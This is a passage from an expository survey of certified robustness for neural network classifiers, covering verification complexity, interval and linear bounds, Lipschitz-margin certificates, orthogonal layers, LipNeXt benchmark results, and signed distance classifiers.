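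Clever methods skip most of the patterns, but probably no method is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds them quickly, and a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the unit $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 when the condition "A or B or not C" is false and 0 when it is true. Adding up one such unit per condition gives a total that is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second total adds up $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each input $x$. On this range, the second total is 0 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. A program that could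 quickly find an input with both totals at 0 could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this type, which is known to be an NP-complete problem.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, point out that the 2017 result is about finding counterexamples. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it once, whereas a proof that none exists may be enormously long. They show that even approximating the range of a network's output is harder than any NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Their result applies to outputs between 0 and 1 and a permitted error below 1/2. (With an error of 1/2, guessing 1/2 for both ends of the range always works.)

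These results are about the worst case, so they don't show how often the networks people care about in practice are hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. Four competing programs solved all 100.

### Interval bounds, worked by hand

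The general proof method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the network with an interval. Each pixel starts as an interval around its original value, and each layer computes the lowest and highest values its outputs could take. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the prediction can't change.

Consider a small network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

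$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad g = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The class depends on the sign of $g$. At the input (1, 0), both units output 1, so $g = 1$. An L-infinity change of up to $r$ keeps $x_1$ between $1 - r$ and $1 + r$, and $x_2$ between $-r$ and $r$.

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at least $1 - 2r$, and so is the difference $x_1 - x_2$. For $r$ up to 0.5, both units therefore output at least $1 - 2r$, and

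$$g \;\ge\; 2(1 - 2r) - 1 \;=\; 1 - 4r$$

This is positive as long as $r$ is below 0.25, so interval bounds certify a radius of 0.25.

The true distance is 0.5. While both units are on, $x_2$ cancels and $g = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) - 1 = 2x_1 - 1$, which reaches zero only when $x_1$ has fallen to 0.5. The interval calculation misses this cancellation because it bounds each unit separately. It adds the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires $x_2 = -r$, to the lowest value of $h_2$, which requires $x_2 = +r$, although no input satisfies both. In a deep network, the bounds can become looser in this way with every layer.

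One remedy is to cut the input box into pieces and bound each separately. If you cut the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal pieces, the two units can disagree about $x_2$ only within one piece, and the certified radius rises to $k/(2k + 2)$:

| Pieces | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.495 |

Splitting the range of each input works well with a few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces.

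Another remedy, linear bound propagation, carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the small network, the intervals show that both units stay on for every $r$ below 0.5. The program can then write each unit's output as a formula in $x_1$ and $x_2$ and add the formulas, which cancels $x_2$. This certifies any radius below 0.5 in a single pass, without cutting anything.

### From relaxation to an exact answer

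Formulas stay exact only while each unit's state is known. Suppose a unit's input $z$ could be anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. An exact description of its output $y$ needs a switch $a$ that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - a)$$

With $a = 1$ these conditions force $y = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $y = 0$. Imposing them on every undecided unit turns verification into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard optimization software can solve exactly. Entesari and colleagues note that this encoding handles ReLU networks in the L1 and L-infinity norms but scales poorly, since every undecided unit adds another binary variable. Tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ leave fewer units undecided and narrow the conditions on the rest.

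Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives a much easier problem, called a relaxation. The unit's output may then lie anywhere in a triangle whose upper edge is

$$y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 3, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.75 at $z = 0$, where the real unit outputs 0. The relaxed network can produce every output the real network can, and some it can't. If the relaxed network's prediction can't change, the real network's can't either, so the method is sound. If the relaxed network's prediction can change, the result is inconclusive, because the change may depend on values the real network never produces.

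Branch and bound recovers completeness. The verifier picks an undecided unit and splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one branch and off in the other. Each branch replaces that unit's triangle with an exact line, which tightens the bounds. The verifier closes every branch where the relaxed margin is positive and splits the others again. It also searches for counterexamples and stops if it finds one. In the worst case, the tree of branches grows exponentially, but good bounds usually let the verifier close most branches early.

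Most of the leading verifiers now combine these techniques. The strongest, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation on a GPU, tightens its relaxations by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent, and splits units by branch and bound. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer encoding.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP contest compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track. The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

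α,β-CROWN won again by settling 3,164 questions, or 93.8%, of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 93.8% depends heavily on the mix of questions. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, concerned small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Leaving those out, its share drops to 90.9%. These benchmarks show how uneven the difficulty is:

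| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Networks from certified training | – | 60 | 63.3% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is roughly 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its questions allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformer questions allow every colour value to change by 1/255, and the proposers had already removed those that a simple method could prove. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other program got past 61.5%. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because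 the proposers had also removed most of the questions with counterexamples. This makes ACT's result hard to judge.

The contest also included a deliberately simple entry that runs a gradient attack, then tries a relaxation, and stops if neither works. It settled nearly half the questions (1,551) but found only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for the winner. Simple attacks are enough to find most of the counterexamples, but proofs require much more elaborate methods.

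### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but Wang and colleagues prove that for any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. So if a classification task has a robust solution, some network solves it with robustness that interval bounds can prove. Their proof constructs this network, but its size grows exponentially, and they show that no efficient general construction exists.

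Certified training uses gradient descent to search for such networks. For each training picture, it uses intervals to compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class, and trains the network on those bounds. Interval training overstates the worst case, which adversarial training may understate.

Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations gives worse results than training with intervals. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that blames the optimization: tighter bounds respond to the weights in a more discontinuous way, which makes gradient descent less effective. The best recent methods mix the two kinds of loss:

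$$\text{loss} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{adversarial loss} + \alpha\,\text{interval loss}$$

In their own version, AD-CERT, the adversarial part trains the network to match the softmax outputs of an adversarially trained teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, lowering the interval weight $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then fell sharply, because the network had become too hard to verify.

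### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Methods are usually compared on CIFAR-10, with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, or 8 grey levels per colour value. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for the SortNet network. SortNet's design limits its Lipschitz constant, an approach that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting. The best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison is AD-CERT's, at 35.84%.

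The best accuracy under known attacks is the 74% mentioned earlier for adversarial training, about 34 percentage points above the best certified accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) still lists 70.69%, from a 2023 network, as the state of the art under attack.

It would be easy to read this as 34 points of robustness that verifiers fail to prove, but the two figures come from different networks. These seven-layer networks from Melis and colleagues allow a closer comparison:

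| Training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (the teacher) | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 pictures tried |
| AD-CERT (the student) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The two bounds for the student differ by less than one percentage point, so its share of correct and robust predictions is known almost exactly. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists an even narrower gap for a network trained with intervals alone, 35.4% under attack and 35.3% certified. A better verifier could barely raise the certified accuracy of either network. Their certified accuracy is low because making them easy to verify also causes them to make many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

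With the same architecture, making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by 5 points. Most of the remaining gap to 74% is between the teacher and the best adversarially trained network, which had far more training data. The attack results give only an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy.

The verifier matters more at smaller perturbation sizes. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks from certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one wider than the other, each tested on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, and the wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two. Across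 the six networks in that benchmark, the verification runs that timed out took the equivalent of 35 days of sequential computing.

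## Certified radii from Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes, which softmax confidence does not. Once the constant is known, computing a certified radius takes one subtraction and one division after the ordinary prediction. It is hard to build networks whose constant is both known and small compared with their margins.

### The margin theorem

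Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores for an input $x$, one per class. The score function has an L2 Lipschitz constant of $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$,

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this to derive a radius from the margin. Suppose the network predicts class $y$, and pick any rival class $j$. The proof takes four steps:

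1. The lead over the rival is $F_y(x) - F_j(x)$. This equals the dot product $v \cdot F(x)$, where $v$ has +1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.
2. When the input moves by $\delta$, the lead therefore changes by $v \cdot (F(x+\delta) - F(x))$.
3. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths. The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{1^2 + (-1)^2} = \sqrt{2}$, and the list of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead therefore falls by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$.
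4. The smallest lead is the margin $m$. As long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$ is below $m$, every lead stays positive and the predicted class stays the same.

This gives the certified radius

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from bounding the change in all the scores together. If that joint change has an L2 norm of at most 1, the gap between the top score and a rival closes fastest when the top score falls by 0.71 and the rival rises by 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If we know only that each score separately changes by at most $L$ per unit of input distance, the top score could fall by $L$ while the rival rises by $L$, so the factor becomes 2. With a margin of 1 and $L = 1$, the radius is 0.71 with the joint bound and 0.5 with separate bounds. The factor also depends on the norm, and in the general version that Brau and colleagues give, it is 2 if you measure both inputs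 and scores in the L-infinity norm and 1 if you use the L1 norm.

Tsuzuku's group also give a finer version that uses the weights of the last layer. It divides the feature-space distance described earlier by $K$, the most that the earlier layers can move the features per unit of change in the picture. The radius is the smallest value, over all rivals, of

$$\frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{K\,\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

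### From softmax odds to a radius

Softmax divides each score by the temperature $T$ and takes exponentials, so the ratio of the two largest outputs $p_1$ and $p_2$ is $e^{m/T}$. Solving for the margin gives $m = T \ln(p_1/p_2)$, and the theorem then gives

$$r = \frac{T\,\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This follows from the margin theorem. It requires $L$ to be a valid Lipschitz bound for the scores before softmax, and $T$ to be the temperature used to produce the outputs.

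Suppose two networks both have $T = 1$ and give the same probabilities for an image, $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_2 = 0.2$. The logarithm of $p_1/p_2 = 3.5$ is 1.25, so the radius is 0.89 for the network with $L = 1$ and 0.00089 for the one with $L = 1{,}000$. The odds contain the whole margin, but converting it into a distance also requires $L$, which the probabilities don't provide.

Temperature doesn't affect the margin either. For the stop sign with scores of 7, 2 and 1, the log odds are 5 at $T = 1$ and 1 at $T = 5$, and multiplying by $T$ gives a margin of 5 in both cases.

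If a program outputs only the confidence $p_1$, we can still certify a smaller radius, because the second-largest output is at most $1 - p_1$. For a confidence of 0.7 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is 0.60 instead of 0.89. A confidence of 0.5 or lower is not enough on its own to certify any radius.

Applying the theorem directly to the softmax outputs also gives a valid radius, but never a larger one than the log-odds formula. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* gives the constant in its title, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) also arrive at 1/2 in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correcting an earlier value of 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities therefore have a constant of at most $L/2$, and the radius is $\sqrt{2}\,(p_1 - p_2)/L$. When $L = 1$, outputs of 0.7 and 0.2 give a radius of 0.71 instead of 0.89. The radius also can't exceed 1.41, however large the margin, because two probabilities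 differ by at most 1. The stop sign's radius would be 1.39 instead of 3.54.

### Multiplying layer constants

A network is a chain of layers. If one layer magnifies a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they magnify it by at most 6, so the product of the layers' constants is a valid $L$ for the whole network. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a linear layer it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

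The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is easy to compute but can be far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, but together they leave every input unchanged. Ten such pairs have a true constant of 1 and a product of $2^{20}$, about a million. For a margin of 10, the certified radius is 7.07 using the true constant and 0.000007 using the product.

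Real networks are less extreme. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times too large. They compared it with the steepest gradient they could find, which may be less than the true constant, so the real factor could be lower. The certified radii were roughly 80 times smaller than the changes the DeepFool attack needed. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and in this network it would have closed only part of the gap between the certified radii and the attack's changes.

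Even the exact constant would be no use for many networks, because ordinary training makes it large. The ResNet-56 that lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07 must have an $L$ of at least 103. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Suppose two training inputs, −1 and 1, have opposite labels, and the score difference is $wx$. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-w})$, which is 0.31 at $w = 1$ and 0.007 at $w = 5$, and keeps falling as $w$ grows. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising $w$, which is the Lipschitz constant here, while the decision boundary stays at 0.

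They prove the same for unconstrained networks in general. If the cross-entropy loss on the training set approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant goes to infinity and the confidence on every training example goes to 100%. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores of any ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz (its constant is then at most 1) without changing any prediction. This answers the common objection that a small Lipschitz constant makes a network too simple to classify well. The constraint limits how steep the scores are but doesn't restrict the shape of the decision boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, which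 it could only memorise. But dividing by $L$ doesn't enlarge any certificate, since the margin shrinks by the same factor as the constant. Larger certificates require a different boundary or a tighter bound on $L$.

### Layers that preserve distance

The product of layer constants becomes much tighter if each layer preserves distances instead of stretching some directions and shrinking others. Orthogonal matrices do this. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, and then

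$$\|Wx\|_2^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = x^\top x = \|x\|_2^2$$

so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which loses distance, so designers often replace it with MaxMin, which sorts the numbers in pairs and loses none of their length. Stacking such layers gives a network with $L = 1$ by design. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is harder, because an ordinary gradient step destroys the property.

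Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

The penalty is zero when $W$ is orthogonal and otherwise grows with the squared entries of the difference. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step replaces every stretching factor $\sigma$ of the matrix with $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. In training, though, the penalty competes with the classification loss and only a few steps fit in each update, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. That may not be enough for a certificate that assumes $L = 1$, because if 50 layers each have a constant of 1.01, their product is 1.64.

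The usual approach today is parameterization, where gradient descent adjusts a free matrix $\theta$ and a fixed formula converts it into an orthogonal $W$. One such formula uses the matrix exponential:

$$A = \theta - \theta^\top, \qquad W = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$$

Flipping $A$ across its diagonal reverses its sign, so $A^\top = -A$. It follows that

$$W^\top W = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = I$$

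and $W$ is orthogonal for every $\theta$. With two inputs, the upper right entry of $A$ is some number $a$, the lower left entry is $-a$, and the diagonal is zero. The exponential is then the rotation by the angle $a$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a & \sin a \\ -\sin a & \cos a \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer preserves length whatever value $a$ takes during training. However, the infinite series has to be truncated, and keeping only $I + A$ would stretch every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$. For $a = 0.1$ this factor is 1.005, and 32 such layers would stretch vectors by 17%.

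The Cayley transform, $(I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$, avoids the series and also turns every such $A$ into an orthogonal matrix, but it needs a matrix inverse. For a fully connected layer, a program can compute $W$ once after training and store it, so predictions take no longer than in an ordinary network. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, are harder to handle. Some methods convert each convolutional layer's input to frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiply each frequency by its own orthogonal matrix, and convert back, both in training and in use.

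A third approach changes the optimizer so that each step takes one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built the largest networks of this kind. Their optimizer removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, forms a matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$ from the rest, and replaces $W$ with $W\exp(A)$, which is orthogonal because both $W$ and $\exp(A)$ are. Because each step is small, two to four terms of the power series for $\exp(A)$ after $I$ are usually enough. Once per pass through the training data, the optimizer resets $W$ to the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without these resets, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

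This optimizer doesn't work on convolution filters, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Hu and colleagues prove that, for images that wrap around at the edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, split among left, right, up and down, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 53.6% with no shifts and to 67.4% with every channel shifted.

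Making every layer 1-Lipschitz is stricter than necessary, as the doubling and halving layers showed. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) instead write the limit for a whole residual block, which adds the output of several layers to its input, as a single matrix inequality and derive weights that satisfy it. This improved accuracy by 3% to 13% over an earlier type of 1-Lipschitz layer on 121 tabular datasets, which are much smaller problems than classifying photographs.

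### Training for margin

A network with $L = 1$ gives correct certificates, but the certified radii can be close to zero. To certify a correctly classified image at radius $\varepsilon$, the network needs a margin above $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$. With $L = 1$, the margin must exceed 0.20 for a radius of 36/255, the usual test radius for these networks, and 1.41 for a radius of 1.

The hinge loss penalises any shortfall. If $M$ is the true class's lead over the best other class, which is negative when the prediction is wrong, the loss is

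$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - M\big)$$

The loss is zero for every picture that already has the required margin, so the gradient comes only from pictures that don't. Tsuzuku and colleagues got a similar effect with cross-entropy by adding $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$ to the scores of all the wrong classes during training, so that the true class ranks first only if its original score leads by more than that amount. They warn that for a very large $\varepsilon$ the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

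GloRo, a method from 2021, turns the certificate into an extra class that means "abstain". Its score is the second-highest score plus the required margin:

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x) + \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose $L = 1$ and the scores are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. For a radius of 36/255, the abstain score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the first class still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. For a radius of 0.25, the abstain score is 1.05, so the network abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the abstain class, which pushes the network towards predictions that are both correct and certified. A later variant, EMMA, adjusts the amount added to the rival scores for each picture according to which rival class is close, and LipNeXt uses it.

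The temperature in the training loss of a 1-Lipschitz network influences where the decision boundary ends up, because the scores can't grow freely. Changing the temperature after training affects only the confidence. With two classes and a margin of 0.2, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 55% and a large loss, so training continues to push the margin wider. At a temperature of 0.01, the confidence is almost exactly 100% and the loss is almost zero, so training concentrates on the pictures the network still misclassifies.

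Béthune and colleagues worked out what happens at very low and very high temperatures. They multiply the scores by their temperature, so their high values are low temperatures here. As the temperature falls towards zero, the network approaches the highest accuracy it can reach on the training data. As the temperature rises, the two-class loss approaches $\ln 2 - M/(2T)$, so minimising the loss means maximising the average lead $M$, which is negative for misclassified pictures. For example, leads of 1, 1 and −0.5 on three pictures average 0.5, which is better than a lead of 0.3 on all three, even though one picture is misclassified. They prove that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, the classifier with the highest average lead is wrong almost half the time.

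On CIFAR-10, changing the temperature or the hinge margin traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy in small 1-Lipschitz networks. The most accurate of them reached 88.2%. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks was partly due to leaving the temperature at its default of 1.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give the clearest demonstration. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of one number in the loss:

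| Number added to the spread of the scores | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The loss divides the scores by the sum of their spread and this number. When the number is 0, halving all the scores leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't push the margins to stay large. When it is 0.1, larger scores reduce the loss. The architecture can therefore reach ordinary accuracy, but no tested setting was good at both tasks.

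### Certified accuracy up to LipNeXt

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, seems to have the highest certified accuracy so far for deterministic L2 certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), from October, names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for the L2 norm. Hu and colleagues list these results for CIFAR-10:

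| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The older AOL network has higher certified accuracy than the smaller LipNeXt at the largest radius, although its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the radius, so comparing them at a single radius can be misleading.

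On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two test radii:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The LipNeXt paper describes the improvement at radius 36/255 as 3 points, but LipNeXt beats BRONet with generated images by only half a point, and LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet. The 8-point gain at radius 1 is more convincing, although LipNeXt is also far larger than the LiResNet it beats there.

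These networks are still much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. The ordinary ImageNet classifier in the calibration study was 77.7% accurate, about 20 points higher than the better LipNeXt. The certified radii are also small for images of this size. The change that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon had an L2 size of about 1.5, larger than either radius.

Larger models achieve higher certified accuracy, at least up to a point. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

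### Attention has no global constant

Most of the largest AI models are transformers, and the theorem cannot certify them because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token, which represents an image patch in a vision transformer, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are computed from products of tokens with each other, so the layer's sensitivity to changes in its input depends on the input itself.

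Two tokens with one number each, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show the problem. With all learned weights set to 1, the first token becomes an average of $a$ and $b$, weighted by the softmax of $a \cdot a$ and $a \cdot b$. At $a = 0$ the weights are equal and the output is $b/2$. As $a$ moves away from 0, the output changes at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{b^2}{4}$$

This is 25.5 for $b = 10$ and about 2,500 for $b = 100$, so no single constant covers all inputs.

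Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite Lipschitz constant exists for images, but it depends on that range. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a modified attention layer that is 1-Lipschitz only for step sizes that depend on the set of permitted inputs. Other designs replace the dot products with squared distances between tokens, which gives a finite constant that grows with the number of tokens. As far as Brau and colleagues know, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt takes some of its design from transformers but uses shifts instead of attention.

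### How much more data would help

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same total computation for each. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. This gain must eventually shrink because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on the easier MNIST digits the curve flattened as it approached that limit.

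They also prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. This can happen when each input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large features. An ordinary classifier reads the tiny feature and is always right. A robust classifier can't use that feature, because an attacker can set it to zero, so it has to learn the arbitrary function one combination at a time. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess on the rest. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no learning method can find it from that much data.

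CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Components 513 to 3,072 account for about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy. When they removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, and certified accuracy fell from 62% to 35%. Ordinary networks evidently rely on faint patterns that small changes to a picture can erase.

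Researchers disagree about whether data or network size is the main obstacle to higher certified accuracy. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that Lipschitz networks tend to underfit. They raised certified accuracy by up to 8.5 points by adding large layers and using generated images. Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even at a radius of 1, but do much worse on new images.

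The LipNeXt results suggest that network size and training data have to increase together. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging the network beyond 256 million parameters improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the network's size then added another 2.5 points.

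## Classifiers that output the distance itself

Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 can give certificates far smaller than the true boundary distance. Suppose a two-class network outputs a single score that is zero on the boundary and changes by at most 1 per unit of L2 distance. A score of 0.2 proves that the boundary is at least 0.2 away, but it could be 2 away. Brau and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate is too small wherever the score grows more slowly than the distance.

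*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, AAAI 2023) had already proposed a way to close this gap. It describes a signed distance classifier, which outputs the distance to the decision boundary instead of a softmax probability, so an output of 0.2 would mean that the boundary is exactly 0.2 away. The paper's network only approximates such a classifier.

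### The output and its gradient

For two classes, the signed distance function is the boundary distance $d(x)$ with a sign that indicates the class:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} d(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the first class} \\ -d(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the second class} \end{cases}$$

The score difference of the linear classifier A, with weights (1, 0), is a signed distance. B and C have the same boundary, but their outputs are 10 and 100 times the signed distance. For the circle of radius 1, the function $\|x\|_2^2 - 1$ gave outputs of 3 and 8 at distances of 1 and 2 from the circle. Dropping the square gives $\|x\|_2 - 1$, which has the same boundary and outputs 1 and 2 at those points.

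The gradient of a signed distance function has length 1 and lies along the shortest path to the boundary. The nearest boundary point is therefore

$$x^* = x - s(x)\,\nabla s(x)$$

At $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is 2 from the centre of the circle, the output is 1 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the output times the gradient from $x$ gives (0.6, 0.8), the closest point on the circle. DeepFool took three steps to reach this point with the squared function.

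A signed distance classifier lets an attacker find the best possible attack in one step. Béthune and colleagues don't consider this a weakness and suggest it may make the classifier easier to interpret. The defender has the same information and can reject any prediction whose distance is smaller than the changes an attacker is likely to make.

With more than two classes, the definition requires the score difference $F_i - F_j$ to equal the signed distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, for every pair. The distance to the nearest boundary is then the smallest difference between the top class's score and any other class's score, which is the margin $m$. The certified radius is therefore $m$, whereas the margin theorem gives $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$.

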